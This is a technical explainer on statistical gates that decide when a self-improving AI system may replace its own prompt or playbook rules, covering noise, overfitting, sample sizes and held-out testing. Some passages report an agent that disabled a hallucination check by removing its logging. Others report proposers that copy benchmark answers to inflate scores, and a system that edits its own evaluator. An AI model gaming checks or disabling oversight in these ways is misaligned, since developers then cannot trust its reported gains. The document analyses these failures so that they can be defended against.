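# Statistical acceptance gates for automated changes to an AI system's own rules

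## Why a higher score is not enough to change a rule

A statistical acceptance gate is a procedure that lets an AI system replace one of its own rules only when there is enough evidence that the new version helps. A rule here is any stored text or logic that steers the system and that the system can edit, such as a line in a prompt, an entry in a playbook, a page of working instructions, or a formula for routing requests. The underlying language model stays the same. Editing text costs much less than retraining a model, and it works even with commercial models whose internals the developer cannot change.

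The hard part is telling a good edit from a bad one. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), lists feedback quality and independent validation among the central constraints on self-improving systems.

### How a system rewrites its own rules

A proposer, usually a language model, reads records of recent work and writes a changed version of the rules, called the candidate. An evaluator (an answer key, a program, an AI judge or a person) scores the candidate's outputs on a selection set, which is a set of examples the developer reserves for this purpose. A gate then compares the candidate with the incumbent, the version now in use, and keeps one of them. The version it keeps becomes the incumbent for the next round, and the proposer starts from that version. A run can repeat this process hundreds of times, often on the same selection set.

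*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies this loop to a skill document, a page or two of instructions that a model reads before each task. A second model proposes additions, deletions and replacements, by default at most four per step. The gate keeps the edited document only if it scores strictly higher on the selection set, so it rejects ties. One surviving rule for spreadsheet work begins "Inspect workbook structure and formulas, then write evaluated static values". Each finished document came from one to four accepted updates, and the longest had just under 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words.

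In OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents*, a tutorial for developers, the rule is a single prompt. The system summarises sections of a drug's regulatory filing, and its first prompt reads "You are a summarization assistant. Given a section of text, produce a summary." Four graders score each summary: a check for chemical names, a check on length, a measure of similarity to the source text, and an AI judge. The prompt passes if three of the four graders pass the summary or if their average score reaches 0.85. Otherwise, another model rewrites the prompt. The gate uses these fixed thresholds instead of comparing two versions of the prompt, and the tutorial's code applies it to one summary of one section at a time.

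*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a playbook of separate entries. Each entry has an identifier, two counters (for example, ctx-00263 has helpful=1 and harmful=0) and a piece of advice, such as a strategy or a common mistake. A simple program merges new entries into the playbook and prunes duplicates. The method does not use a score to decide whether to add an entry. The playbook still raised accuracy on FiNER, a test of labelling financial documents, from 70.7% to 78.3%. When the experimenters told a model to inject harmful advice at every fifth step, accuracy still reached 76.1%. It fell below the starting point only when they did so at every step.

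A system can improve without a gate. The case for having one rests on how many proposed edits do damage, and that share can be large even though proposers write their edits to fix failures they have seen. *VACE* (2026) reports 44 comparisons between a proposed change to an agent's harness (the prompts, tools and code around the model) and the version in use. The change raised the validation score in 25 comparisons, lowered it in 17 and tied in 2. Because the scores are noisy, some of the 25 may not be real improvements. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and scored every candidate on 600 examples that were not used for selection. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the version in use, depending on the setting, and the average effect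 was a loss of between 0.2 and 13.5 points.

### A support agent and its rulebook

Suppose a company runs a customer-support agent from a rulebook and tests each version on the same 200 past tickets. The incumbent resolves 120 of them correctly, or 60%. The proposer adds a line about refunds for late deliveries, and with that line the agent resolves 130, or 65%. Ticket by ticket, the comparison looks like this:

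| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 112 | 8 | 120 |
| Incumbent wrong | 18 | 62 | 80 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The 18 tickets that only the candidate gets right are wins, and the 8 that only the incumbent gets right are losses. Together they make 26 discordant pairs. The other 174 tickets come out the same under both rulebooks, so they don't show which one is better.

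Greedy acceptance means keeping any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent on the selection set. It would accept the refund line immediately. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes it as the near-universal rule in self-improving agents and names its two kinds of mistake. A false commit is accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. If the candidate is worse, the mistake is also a harmful commit. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds that the average hides the losses. With the refund line, eight customers whose problems the old rulebook handled would now get a wrong answer. Greedy acceptance would also keep a candidate with 100 wins and 99 losses.

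### Where five extra points can come from

The refund line may really help, but three kinds of error could also produce the five points, and they need different remedies.

Sampling error comes from the choice of examples. The 200 tickets stand in for all the tickets that customers will send, and another 200 would have given different scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. If a model has an even chance of getting each question right, its number of correct answers has a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of 5, so a gap of 2 is too small to show that one model is better. This holds even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many tickets.

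Run-to-run variation arises because language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same agent with the same rulebook can resolve a ticket in one run and fail in the next. Suppose the agent has an even chance of resolving each of 52 of the 200 tickets and always gets the same result on the rest. Two runs with the incumbent rulebook will then disagree on about 26 tickets, so comparing the rulebook with itself yields as many discordant pairs as the refund line did. Averaging several runs per ticket reduces this error but, as Wang stresses, does not reduce the error from the choice of tickets.

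Evaluator bias is a consistent error in scoring, and OpenAI's tutorial contains two examples. Its length grader gives full marks to any summary of 80 to 120 words, however much the section contains, and 0.2 to a summary of 200 words. Its chemical-name grader looks for exact strings from a list that includes P, the symbol for phosphorus, so any capital P in the text counts as a chemical. In the tutorial's worked example, the only listed strings in the section are "P" and "Water". The summary scores 0.5 because it gets credit for the P in "Pyruvate" but has "water" in lower case. The code then turns this low score into feedback about missing chemical names and sends it to the model that rewrites the prompt.

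Scoring ten thousand more sections would not help with any of this, because the average would only become a more precise estimate of the wrong number. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) deliberately tests an extreme case in which the judge rewards completion of the harmful objective on malicious tasks, so SkillOpt's gate adopts whichever edit makes the agent better at doing harm. Statistical gates deal with sampling error and run-to-run variation, but finding a biased evaluator takes separate checks against human judgments or known answers.

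### How many worthless changes get through

Suppose the refund line is worthless, and merely alters 26 outcomes at random. Each discordant pair is then a fair coin toss between a win and a loss, and the candidate scores higher whenever at least 14 of the 26 tosses are wins. Exactly 13 wins, a tie, happens 15.5% of the time. The remaining 84.5% splits evenly, so the worthless line beats the incumbent about 42% of the time. If the proposer offers twenty changes like this, greedy acceptance installs about eight of them. (A gate that let ties through would install eleven or twelve.)

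A larger selection set does not stop greedy acceptance from letting worthless changes through. With 2,000 tickets and 260 discordant pairs, ties become rarer, and the chance that a worthless change scores higher rises to between 47 and 48%. The larger set does help to reject harmful changes. If a change truly lowers the score by 2 points, with 11 wins for every 15 losses, greedy acceptance lets it through about 16% of the time with 26 discordant pairs and about 0.5% of the time with 260.

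Worthless lines by definition do not lower accuracy, but the agent has to read them and the proposer builds on them. The process that accepts them also lets in moderately harmful lines. ZayxShawn compares greedy acceptance to testing many hypotheses on one dataset and keeping whatever reaches significance. In experiments with small models, 30 to 100% of greedy commits were false, depending on the set-up.

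Greedy acceptance works much better when the real gains are large. Yang and colleagues use it, and their skill document for spreadsheets raised GPT-5.5's score from 41.8% to 80.7% on test questions kept separate from the selection set. A 39-point gain is convincing without a significance test. Greedy acceptance is less reliable for changes worth a few points or less, and most proposed changes are that small after the first easy improvements.

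### The winner's curse

Choosing the best of several candidates adds another problem, because the best of several noisy scores is, on average, too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose two candidates have no true gain, and noise independently gives each a measured gain of +5 or −5 points with equal chance. At least one shows +5 three times in four, so the higher-scoring candidate's measured gain averages 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 5 = 2.5 points, even though its true gain is zero. The bias comes from picking the higher score, since each measurement is unbiased on its own.

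The curse gets worse with more candidates. On the 200 tickets, a worthless change's measured gain depends on 26 coin tosses and has a standard deviation of about five tickets. By the standard formula that Hu and Tang use, the best of four independent noisy scores is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the truth, and the best of sixteen is 1.77 above it. The best of sixteen worthless rewrites would therefore appear to gain about nine tickets, compared with the refund line's ten. Real candidates share part of their error because they are all compared with the same incumbent on the same tickets. At the degree of sharing that Hu and Tang measured, the apparent gain would still be six or seven tickets. The refund line's gain of ten is therefore fairly promising if it was the only candidate, but much less so if it was the best of sixteen.

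A higher score can mislead even when there is only one candidate, because acceptance is itself a kind of selection. Hu and Tang consider a change whose true effect is one standard deviation of the noise below zero. For the support agent, this would be a line that lowers its true score by about 2.5 points. Greedy acceptance lets such a change in 16% of the time, and the measured gain in those cases averages 1.3 points, so the log records a small improvement even though the agent has become worse.

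The score used to select changes is therefore a poor measure of progress. Held-out gain, the improvement on examples that played no part in proposing or selecting changes, is a better one. In Hu and Tang's greedy runs, the final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection examples, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

### What a statistical gate demands

A statistical test calculates how likely luck alone would be to produce a result at least as good as the one observed if the change were worthless. The gate accepts the candidate if this probability is no higher than the significance level, α, which is the highest chance of accepting a non-improving candidate that a single test allows. A common choice is 5%. At that level, testing twenty worthless changes leads to at most one false commit on average, compared with about eight under greedy acceptance.

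A gate also rejects some real improvements. Power is the chance that it accepts a candidate that is better by a stated amount, and with few examples that chance can be very low. In a test with only ten discordant pairs, luck alone gives eight or more wins 5.5% of the time, so a gate at the 5% level requires nine. A candidate that truly wins seven discordant pairs in ten will reach nine only 15% of the time, so the gate rejects a real and fairly large improvement the other 85% of the time. More examples raise the power. A looser α does too, but it also lets in more worthless changes.

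A confidence bound expresses the same caution in the units of the score. The incumbent resolved 60% of the 200 tickets, and the 95% lower confidence bound on its true accuracy is about 54%. If the test were repeated many times, bounds computed this way should fall below the true value at least 95% of the time. A gate can require the lower bound on the candidate's gain to be above zero. Wang and colleagues point out that α in their gate can be read as either a significance threshold or a requirement on a lower bound.

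Gates built from these parts differ mainly in the evidence they require. Some require a rule to have been used a minimum number of times. Paired comparisons run both versions on the same examples and weigh wins against losses. Sequential tests check the evidence as it arrives and stop once it is strong enough, so they need fewer examples when a change is clearly good. A system that proposes hundreds of changes also needs an error budget, a total allowance for false commits divided among all the tests in a run, because even a 5% risk per test adds up. Spot checks compare a sample of the evaluator's verdicts with human judgement or known answers to find out whether the scores can be trusted.

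## Preparing the comparison and measuring its noise

A gate with a 5% significance level passes at most 5% of worthless changes only if the developer chooses the score, the tickets and how many to test before seeing any results. A developer who can later switch scores, drop inconvenient tickets or test another hundred has several chances to pass a worthless change, so the rate of false commits rises above 5%. An automated loop that retries after every failure also raises the rate, even if nobody intends it to.

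### What to settle in advance

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the proof with a statistical test and sets out a procedure for running it. The developer may try candidates freely on development data, but then picks one and freezes it, along with the incumbent, the score, the way of sampling examples and the test. The system opens a numbered attempt and sets aside that attempt's share of the error budget before revealing any results. It also logs failed and interrupted attempts, and a restart must not reset the numbering.

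For the support agent's refund line, the declaration might look like this:

| Item | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Versions | The current rulebook with and without the refund line, on the same model version, temperature and length limit |
| Score | Share of tickets resolved correctly according to the answer key |
| Population | Tickets from the last six months, one per customer, drawn at random |
| Smallest improvement worth having | 5 points |
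| Test | One-sided paired test, α = 5% |
| Stopping rule | 315 tickets, one look at the result, no extension |

The declaration should include the settings around the rulebook because they can change the score even when the rules stay the same. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined why automatic changes to agents' harnesses improved scores, and found that in many settings overfitting or extra computation at test time explained a large share of the gains. A rule such as "check your answer three times" may help only because the agent does three times the work, so a limit on computation is worth declaring too.

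A model may not run with the settings requested. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a support assistant for the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory and a second system that diagnoses its bad answers. The team set the temperature to 0, which should remove most of the randomness from a model's choice of words, but the service that passed requests to the model ignored the setting. Two otherwise identical runs produced different search queries for all 78 questions, and the differences changed the final diagnosis 16% of the time. The team now stores the queries and reuses them.

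The population also needs care because questions repeat in their logs. The 1,229 support sessions contained only 927 distinct opening questions, and one question appeared 33 times. A rule that fixes the answer to that question could be credited with 33 wins for one piece of evidence.

A declaration can also name the cases that should change. Jiang and colleagues list target cases that a proposed change should fix and control cases that it should leave alone. They accepted three of twelve changes to the diagnostic system this way, and its agreement with human experts rose from 108 to 123 of 150 cases. On the 52 cases that they kept out of all design decisions, agreement rose from 35 to 40, which is weak evidence of improvement. If the changes broke just one of those cases, they fixed six, and chance alone would produce a split at least that favorable about 6% of the time. In *Agentic Harness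 Engineering* (2026), the editing agent records which tasks each edit should fix and which it might break, and the next round's results either confirm the edit or lead to its removal.

### One version, or a way of making versions

A test of the refund line gives evidence about one rulebook, but the company might be deciding something else, for example whether to let the proposer rewrite the rulebook every night. Wu and colleagues treat a fixed version and the procedure that produces versions as separate targets. One observation of a fixed version is a pair of scores on one fresh example, while one observation of a procedure is a complete fresh run, from the same starting rulebook to a scored outcome. Ten thousand tickets scored with a single run's final rulebook therefore still amount to one observation of the procedure. Even a procedure that does well on average can produce a bad rulebook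 on a particular night.

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) found that whole runs can differ a lot. They retested two methods that let a web-browsing agent write notes after each task and read them in later ones. Agent Workflow Memory stores step-by-step routines from successful tasks, while ReasoningBank stores more general lessons from both successes and failures. Neither method tests whether a note helps before storing it. The agent ran on GPT-5-mini and attempted 812 tasks from WebArena, 910 from VisualWebArena and 267 from SCUBA, which covers customer-management software. The model that wrote the notes received the benchmark's own evaluation of each task, because AI judges had proved noisy.

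The team ran each setting three times. Even without notes, the agent's best and worst runs on WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks differed by 4.4 points. With ReasoningBank, that gap grew to 7.8 points, and on 48 tasks that span several websites, the gap grew from 2.1 to 10.4 points. In 24 comparisons, covering two methods and twelve groups of tasks, the spread between runs grew in 17, and in 11 of those it grew by more than half. A standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate, and both methods share the same baseline runs, so no single figure is very reliable on its own, though the overall direction is more convincing.

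Average success rates, in percent, barely moved:

| | WebArena | VisualWebArena | SCUBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 54.8 | 54.9 | 29.7 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1 | 54.5 | 28.0 |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3 | 55.6 | 31.1 |

A test on the run averages gave p = 0.23 for ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain on WebArena, so luck could easily account for the gain. But three runs on each side can reveal only large differences, so the result doesn't show that the method is useless.

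Task order mattered more. WebArena's default order starts with easy tasks. The agent without notes succeeds about 75% of the time at first and less than 40% after roughly the 150th task. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank's average gain of 1.5 points became a loss of 4.5. A company that tested only the default order would have adopted a procedure that makes its agent worse on ordinary traffic.

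Some of the loss came from notes that carried bad methods into later tasks. The map website sometimes failed to load in time, so the agent estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the surface of a globe. The estimate was occasionally right, and the method went into memory. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent used the method in later tasks. Other notes contained advice to use programming interfaces, although the agent could only use a browser. Giving the note-writer the scoring rubrics, the website's error messages and clearer instructions raised the score on one shuffled order from 49.8% to 52.7%. Across both shuffled orders, these changes recovered 31% of the loss, but the agent still scored lower than it did without notes.

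### Separate data for separate jobs

Many systems use the same selection set to choose among candidates and to decide whether to adopt the chosen one. Wu and colleagues split the data into four sets. The proposer learns from the proposal data. The system uses the selection data to pick the most promising candidate, and only after freezing that candidate does it use the confirmation data to decide whether to replace the incumbent. The audit data influence no decision, and the developer uses them at the end to measure what the whole process achieved.

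Their demonstration used an image classifier, not written rules, but it illustrates the purpose of the split. They divided the images into 49,977 for training, 13,769 for selection, 49,968 for confirmation and 12,804 for the audit. In each of two rounds, they trained three candidates and tested the best one on 25,000 random draws from the confirmation pool.

| | Gain on selection data | Gain on confirmation data | Wins and losses | Decision |
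|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 11.7 points | 11.9 points | 3,941 and 954 | Accept |
| Round 2 | 0.43 points | −0.02 points | 401 and 405 | Keep incumbent |

Greedy acceptance on the selection data would have installed the second candidate too. The audit later put its advantage at 0.04 points.

The separation fails if the proposer can read failures from the selection set. It can then write rules that fit only those examples or, in the extreme case, copy the answers. Mitra and Mahmud (2026) deliberately tried this in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*. Their prompt optimiser scored 95.3% when it could read the test examples and 73.4% when it could not.

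A significance test does not protect against this. Suppose a worthless line wins 13 tickets and loses 13, but the proposer has also copied the answers to 12 other tickets, all of which the incumbent got wrong, into the rulebook. The count becomes 25 wins to 13 losses. A result at least that good would occur by chance less than 4% of the time, so the line passes at the 5% level even though it won't help future customers.

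Milder leaks have smaller effects. In Mitra and Mahmud's main experiments, the validation examples were used to choose the final prompt in most runs and, from the second round on, also served as feedback. Over 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on the validation examples and by 5.2 on unseen ones. The winner's curse probably accounts for part of the difference. Mitra and Mahmud also searched the finished prompts for eight-word sequences copied from the benchmark and found only stock phrases, but such a search cannot detect paraphrase.

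The straightforward remedy is to hide the validation inputs and outputs from the model that rewrites the prompt, as in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026). *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that even an overall average score leaks information about the validation set if it is used repeatedly to decide what to keep or when to stop, and recommends a final set that has not been used before.

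Small evaluation sets make these problems worse. In a project on AI-written clinical notes, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), prompt searches raised scores by five to seven points on 20 consultations, but the gains vanished on 47 held-out ones. One of these gains came from 8 wins and 3 losses. Under a later rule, the project measured the baseline on the held-out set before the search began, opened that set once at the end, and saved a new prompt only if it won there. It saved no new prompts under this rule. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found similar results for coding agents. When the search and test tasks were separate, success rates changed by +1.2, 0.0 and −1.4 points in three settings.

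### What the system must not be able to edit

A system that can edit its own gate can get any change accepted. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the evaluator, access to the confirmation data, the test code and the record of the error budget in a protected layer. An agent with access to the answer key could raise its score without resolving more tickets. The error budget record needs protection because repeated testing makes a false acceptance more likely. If each test has a 5% risk of accepting a change with no benefit, that change has a 64% chance of passing at least once in twenty independent tries.

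*Agentic Harness Engineering* does this with file permissions. The editing agent can write only inside its own workspace, and the run records, the program that checks answers and the model's configuration are read-only. The agent therefore cannot disable the checks, switch to a stronger model or raise the reasoning budget. Liu and Long (2026) note in *Masked Erosion* that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, did disable a check by removing the logging its hallucination detector relied on.

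Sometimes the evaluator needs to change. In OpenAI's tutorial, the chemical-name grader counts any capital P as phosphorus, which a developer would want to fix. But the fix changes every prompt's score, and a prompt that won under the old grader may lose under the new one. The developer has to justify the new grader with evidence other than higher scores, such as closer agreement with human labels, because a more lenient grader always produces higher scores. After the switch, the developer has to score the incumbent again, and evidence gathered under the old grader no longer supports a pending change.

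### Scoring something that has not changed

The easiest way to measure a comparison's noise is to score the incumbent rulebook several times. For example, the support agent resolves each of 52 tickets half the time. Its score varies around 120 with a standard deviation of 3.6 tickets, and the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 5.1. A gain of five tickets is therefore an ordinary result even when a rulebook is compared with itself.

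Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) based their study *Phantom Gains* on this idea. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds with several methods. In two of them, the model learned from its own solutions, keeping either those that reached the correct answer or those that matched its majority vote. In a third, it learned from a stronger model. They also ran a frozen copy through the same evaluation. Any apparent learning in the frozen copy had to be measurement error, so the measurement problems carry over to rule editing even though the study was about training.

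With one answer per problem at temperature 0, the frozen copy appeared to learn 6 of 200 mathematics problems and forget 9. Most of these apparent changes came from how servers batch requests. With 64 requests in progress at once, 8% of the verdicts changed between two passes, compared with 2% with one request at a time. The better fix was to sample 128 answers per problem and count a change only when the success rate clearly crossed one half. The same comparison then showed one problem forgotten and none learned.

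A popular measure of new ability was no more reliable. It counts a problem as newly within reach if the original model failed in all its attempts and the trained one succeeded at least once. The frozen copy "gained" 7 of 25 hard problems, or 28%, each through one lucky answer in 128 attempts. Requiring two successes brought that to zero, but the stricter rule still had a false rate of 5.8% over all 110 ordered comparisons among the study's eleven separate evaluations of the untrained model. Measuring the noise once is therefore not enough. With only four evaluations, the estimate could have been anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%, and it settled to within two percentage points only at nine.

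Xu and colleagues replaced the threshold with a separate significance test for each problem, against the pooled 1,408 answers of the untrained model. These tests raised no false alarms on any of the eleven evaluations and still detected real gains. The model that learned from a stronger one improved on 8 to 11 of the 22 hardest problems in each run, while the self-trained models improved on at most 2.

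Four other mistakes in the study would also mislead a gate:

- A fixed length limit made the most effective method look the most destructive. The model had picked up its teacher's long-winded style, and the share of answers cut off rose from 16.5% to 65.3%.
- A pilot with 112 problems produced 24 changes of state, when the comparison needed about 249 per method.
- Training by majority vote raised accuracy by 4.0 points in one run and lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 in two others.
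- Ten test prompts suggested that the model had become 10 points less likely to refuse harmful requests. The drop disappeared with fifty prompts.

The frozen copy also helped show that some damage was real. Training on correct solutions raised average accuracy by 5.6 points on 1,163 borderline problems, but the model lost 106 problems it had solved before. A frozen model measured equally often lost about 8.

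### Testing the gate on known changes

Scoring the incumbent repeatedly measures the noise, and passing two identical versions through the complete gate shows how often it accepts a change because of noise alone. In 100 such trials, a gate at the 5% level should accept about five or fewer. A sound gate would accept eleven or more only about 1% of the time, so that result suggests a fault, such as comparing fresh candidate scores with one old, unlucky score for the incumbent.

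Both versions have to run afresh. If the system reuses stored answers, identical rulebooks will agree perfectly and the check won't measure any noise. Jiang and colleagues avoided this with an edit that changed a prompt's wording but not its meaning. It altered 9 of 171 diagnoses in one run and 11 in another. Only two diagnoses changed in both runs, so they could not eliminate the noise by removing a few unstable cases. In a test by So and colleagues, greedy acceptance accepted 36% of edits that did nothing.

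Testing an unchanged version also controls for regression to the mean. Developers tend to try a new rule on the tickets that failed. Of the support agent's 80 failures, about 26 come from tickets it resolves half the time, so running the old rulebook again will resolve about 13 of them. A fair test compares the new rulebook with a fresh run of the old one, which is how Jiang and colleagues measure their repairs.

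To test whether the gate accepts useful changes, the developer plants a known improvement, since comparing identical versions can't show this. ZayxShawn put a harmful instruction into an agent's prompt, so removing it was a large and certain gain. Two statistical gates accepted only that removal, while greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, 30 to 42% of them false. With a milder instruction, whose removal gained 18 points, ZayxShawn's gate kept most of the gain.

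Smaller gains are a harder test. In an experiment by So and colleagues, versions were compared on 40 tasks after the researchers planted an edit that improved the score by 7.5 points. A paired test at the 5% significance level accepted the edit only 8% of the time, while greedy acceptance accepted it 96% of the time. The paired test does well on the first check, so a developer who saw only that check would have thought this gate excellent. Loosening the significance level to 20% raised the paired test's acceptance rate for the edit to 54%.

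Planted regressions test whether the gate blocks harmful changes, and they should vary in subtlety. *Harmony Harness* (2026) used three grades to test a judge that looks for edits tailored to the benchmark, from tell-tale strings to policies that sound reasonable but hold only for the benchmark's mix of cases. It also included sound edits that look suspicious, since a judge that rejects those does more harm than good. If a planted regression gets through, either the sample is too small or the score does not measure the harm. For example, So and colleagues deleted safety rules that overlapped with others. The tests showed hardly any harm because the remaining rules still prevented it, and greedy acceptance let 63% of these deletions through. More tasks of the same kind would not have exposed the loss.

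### How many examples the test needs

The formula for the sample size uses the noise measurements. Each example scores +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The average score is the true gain Δ, the fraction of wins minus the fraction of losses. The average squared score is the discordant share d, the fraction of examples that are wins or losses, because squaring turns both +1 and −1 into 1. The variance is therefore d − Δ², and the measured gain over n independent examples has a standard error of √((d − Δ²)/n).

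To pass, the measured gain must exceed zero by z_α standard errors, where z_α = 1.645 for a one-sided test at 5%. The measured gain falls below the true one half the time, so the true gain needs a further margin. For 80% power that margin is z_β = 0.842 standard errors. Setting Δ equal to (z_α + z_β) standard errors and solving for n gives

n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² (d − Δ²) / Δ²

For the refund line, d = 0.13 and Δ = 0.05. The first factor is 2.487² = 6.18 and the rest is 0.1275/0.0025 = 51, so the test needs about 315 tickets. With the original 200, power would be about 63%. The formula uses a normal approximation. An exact test would have about 75% power with 315 tickets, because its threshold can move only by whole tickets.

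| True gain | d = 0.06 | d = 0.13 | d = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 140 | 315 | 640 |
| 3 points | 410 | 890 | 1,780 |
| 2 points | 920 | 2,000 | 4,010 |

Detecting a 2-point improvement instead of a 5-point one takes more than six times as many test cases, so the declaration should state the smallest improvement worth having. The discordant share, meaning the fraction of cases on which the two versions disagree, also matters. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a 3.0-point gain between versions that rarely disagreed was better evidence than a 3.5-point gain between versions that often disagreed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) bases its sample sizes on how often two models disagree rather than on how hard the benchmark is.

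Comparing the incumbent with itself gives a first estimate of d, and a candidate that changes a lot of behaviour will raise it. If most of the disagreement is run-to-run variation, collecting several answers per question makes smaller differences detectable. In a worked example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), going from one answer per question to ten cut the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

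Standard sample-size calculators can mislead users planning a paired comparison. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3 between their results. A two-sided paired test needs 1,028 questions in this case. With three of five common formulas and tools, a user who calculates the size for two separate samples and scales it down for the correlation gets 515, because the calculation gives the size of each sample and reflects only one model's variance. The test needs even more questions when some of them are related. When Kotawala accounted for similarity between questions on the same subject, the benchmark was too small to separate six of the nine neighbouring pairs in a leaderboard's top ten, up from four.

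## Requiring a minimum number of uses

The sample sizes above apply when the developer runs a separate test for each change. Many systems instead keep a tally for each rule while the agent does its ordinary work. The simplest gate based on this tally is a minimum use count, which bars the system from promoting, rewriting or deleting a rule until the agent has applied it N times. This requires no extra runs and keeps the system from acting on one lucky or unlucky case.

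### What counts as a use

The minimum should apply to how often the rule fired, meaning that its condition held and the agent could act on it. The agent may handle far more cases than that while the rule is in the rulebook. Suppose the support agent's rulebook has a line about damaged parcels, which come up in 4% of tickets. After 30 tickets, the line has most likely fired once or not at all. A developer would need about 750 tickets to expect 30 uses, and about 1,000 to have a 95% chance of at least 30.

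Some systems store their rules outside the prompt and search for relevant ones when a task begins, which makes it easier to log when a rule is used. *SkillForge* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a use whenever the search returns a skill, although the agent may then ignore it. In Zhang and colleagues' playbook, the agent marks which entries helped or misled it. These marks track actual use more closely, but they rely on the agent's account of its own work.

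### How little a short record proves

A rule that has been used 30 times without a failure could still fail almost one time in ten. If a rule fails with probability q on each use, it gets through 30 independent uses without failing with probability (1 − q)³⁰. That probability falls to 5% at q = 9.5%, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 9.5%.

For records that include failures, the Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are compatible with the count. With p the observed success rate, n the number of uses and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its lower end is

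[p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

A rule with 15 successes in 20 uses has an observed rate of 75%, but the interval runs from 53% to 89%.

*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) uses the lower end of a confidence interval for each rule's accuracy to settle conflicts between text-matching rules written by a language model. A rule that was right 2 times out of 2 gets 34%, and one that was right 95 times out of 100 gets 89%, so the second rule takes priority. One rule, for spotting quantities in court decisions, matched only two passages in the development data and was right both times. But it also matched case numbers such as 1432/03, and the score on the test data was 5.7 out of 100.

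A Beta prior also discounts short records, by treating each rule as if it had been used a few times before the real count began. With one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, the estimate is (successes + 1)/(uses + 2). An untried rule starts at 50%, and a single failure takes it to 33% instead of zero. With this light prior, 2 out of 2 becomes 75%, still ahead of 15 out of 20 at 73%. With ten imaginary uses, split evenly between successes and failures, the order reverses, to 58% and 67%. *R² Flow* (2026) keeps the whole Beta distribution and bases decisions on its quantiles, not its average. With the light prior, the 5% quantile is 37% for 2 out of 2 and 56% for 15 out of 20. Only outcomes verified by an independent check, such as a unit test, count as evidence.

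*EvolveR* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the light prior to a library of principles that an agent draws from its past attempts at answering questions. A periodic sweep removes any principle that scores below 0.3. The paper states no minimum number of uses, but the formula implies a minimum of two, because one failure leaves a score of 0.33 and two failures leave 0.25. If the agent answers 40% of questions correctly, a principle that makes no difference will fail its first two uses 36% of the time.

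The scores are informative about quality. When the EvolveR team labelled 100 principles by hand, 82% of those with high scores were correct and specific enough to act on, compared with 26% of those with low scores. It is less clear whether deleting low-scoring principles helps. The system's average accuracy stayed between 26.5% and 27.6% with deletion thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, and was highest at 0.9. An untried principle scores 0.5, so a threshold of 0.9 should delete nearly every principle at each sweep. Pruning therefore probably had little effect on the system's performance.

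### Choosing the number

For a rule that must rarely fail, the minimum number of uses, N, depends on q, the highest failure rate the developer can tolerate. Solving (1 − q)ᴺ = 0.05 gives N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q), or roughly 3/q.

| Failure rate to rule out | Uses needed, with no failures | Tickets, if the rule fires in 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 725 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,475 |
| 2% | 149 | 3,725 |
| 1% | 299 | 7,475 |

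These figures allow no failures at all. A single failure in 30 uses raises the upper limit from 9.5% to about 15%.

For deletion, there are two errors to balance. Suppose a gate waits for N uses and then deletes any rule with a success rate below 45%:

| Uses before the decision | Chance of deleting a rule that works 60% of the time | Chance of keeping a rule that works 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
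| 3 | 35% | 22% |
| 5 | 32% | 16% |
| 10 | 17% | 15% |
| 20 | 6% | 11% |
| 50 | 2% | 1% |

Some published thresholds are near the top of this table. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) includes a baseline that deletes the lowest-scoring 20% of eligible skills every second round, sparing only those retrieved fewer than three times. Because it always deletes a fixed share, it will start deleting good skills once the bad ones are gone. By default, *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) retires a skill when its failure count, including the prior's, reaches four and its estimated success rate is below 45%. With a prior of one success and one failure, three real failures and at most two real successes are enough to retire a skill. A skill that works 60% of the time has a 32% chance of meeting that condition within five uses, and its total risk is higher because the system can check again after every later use.

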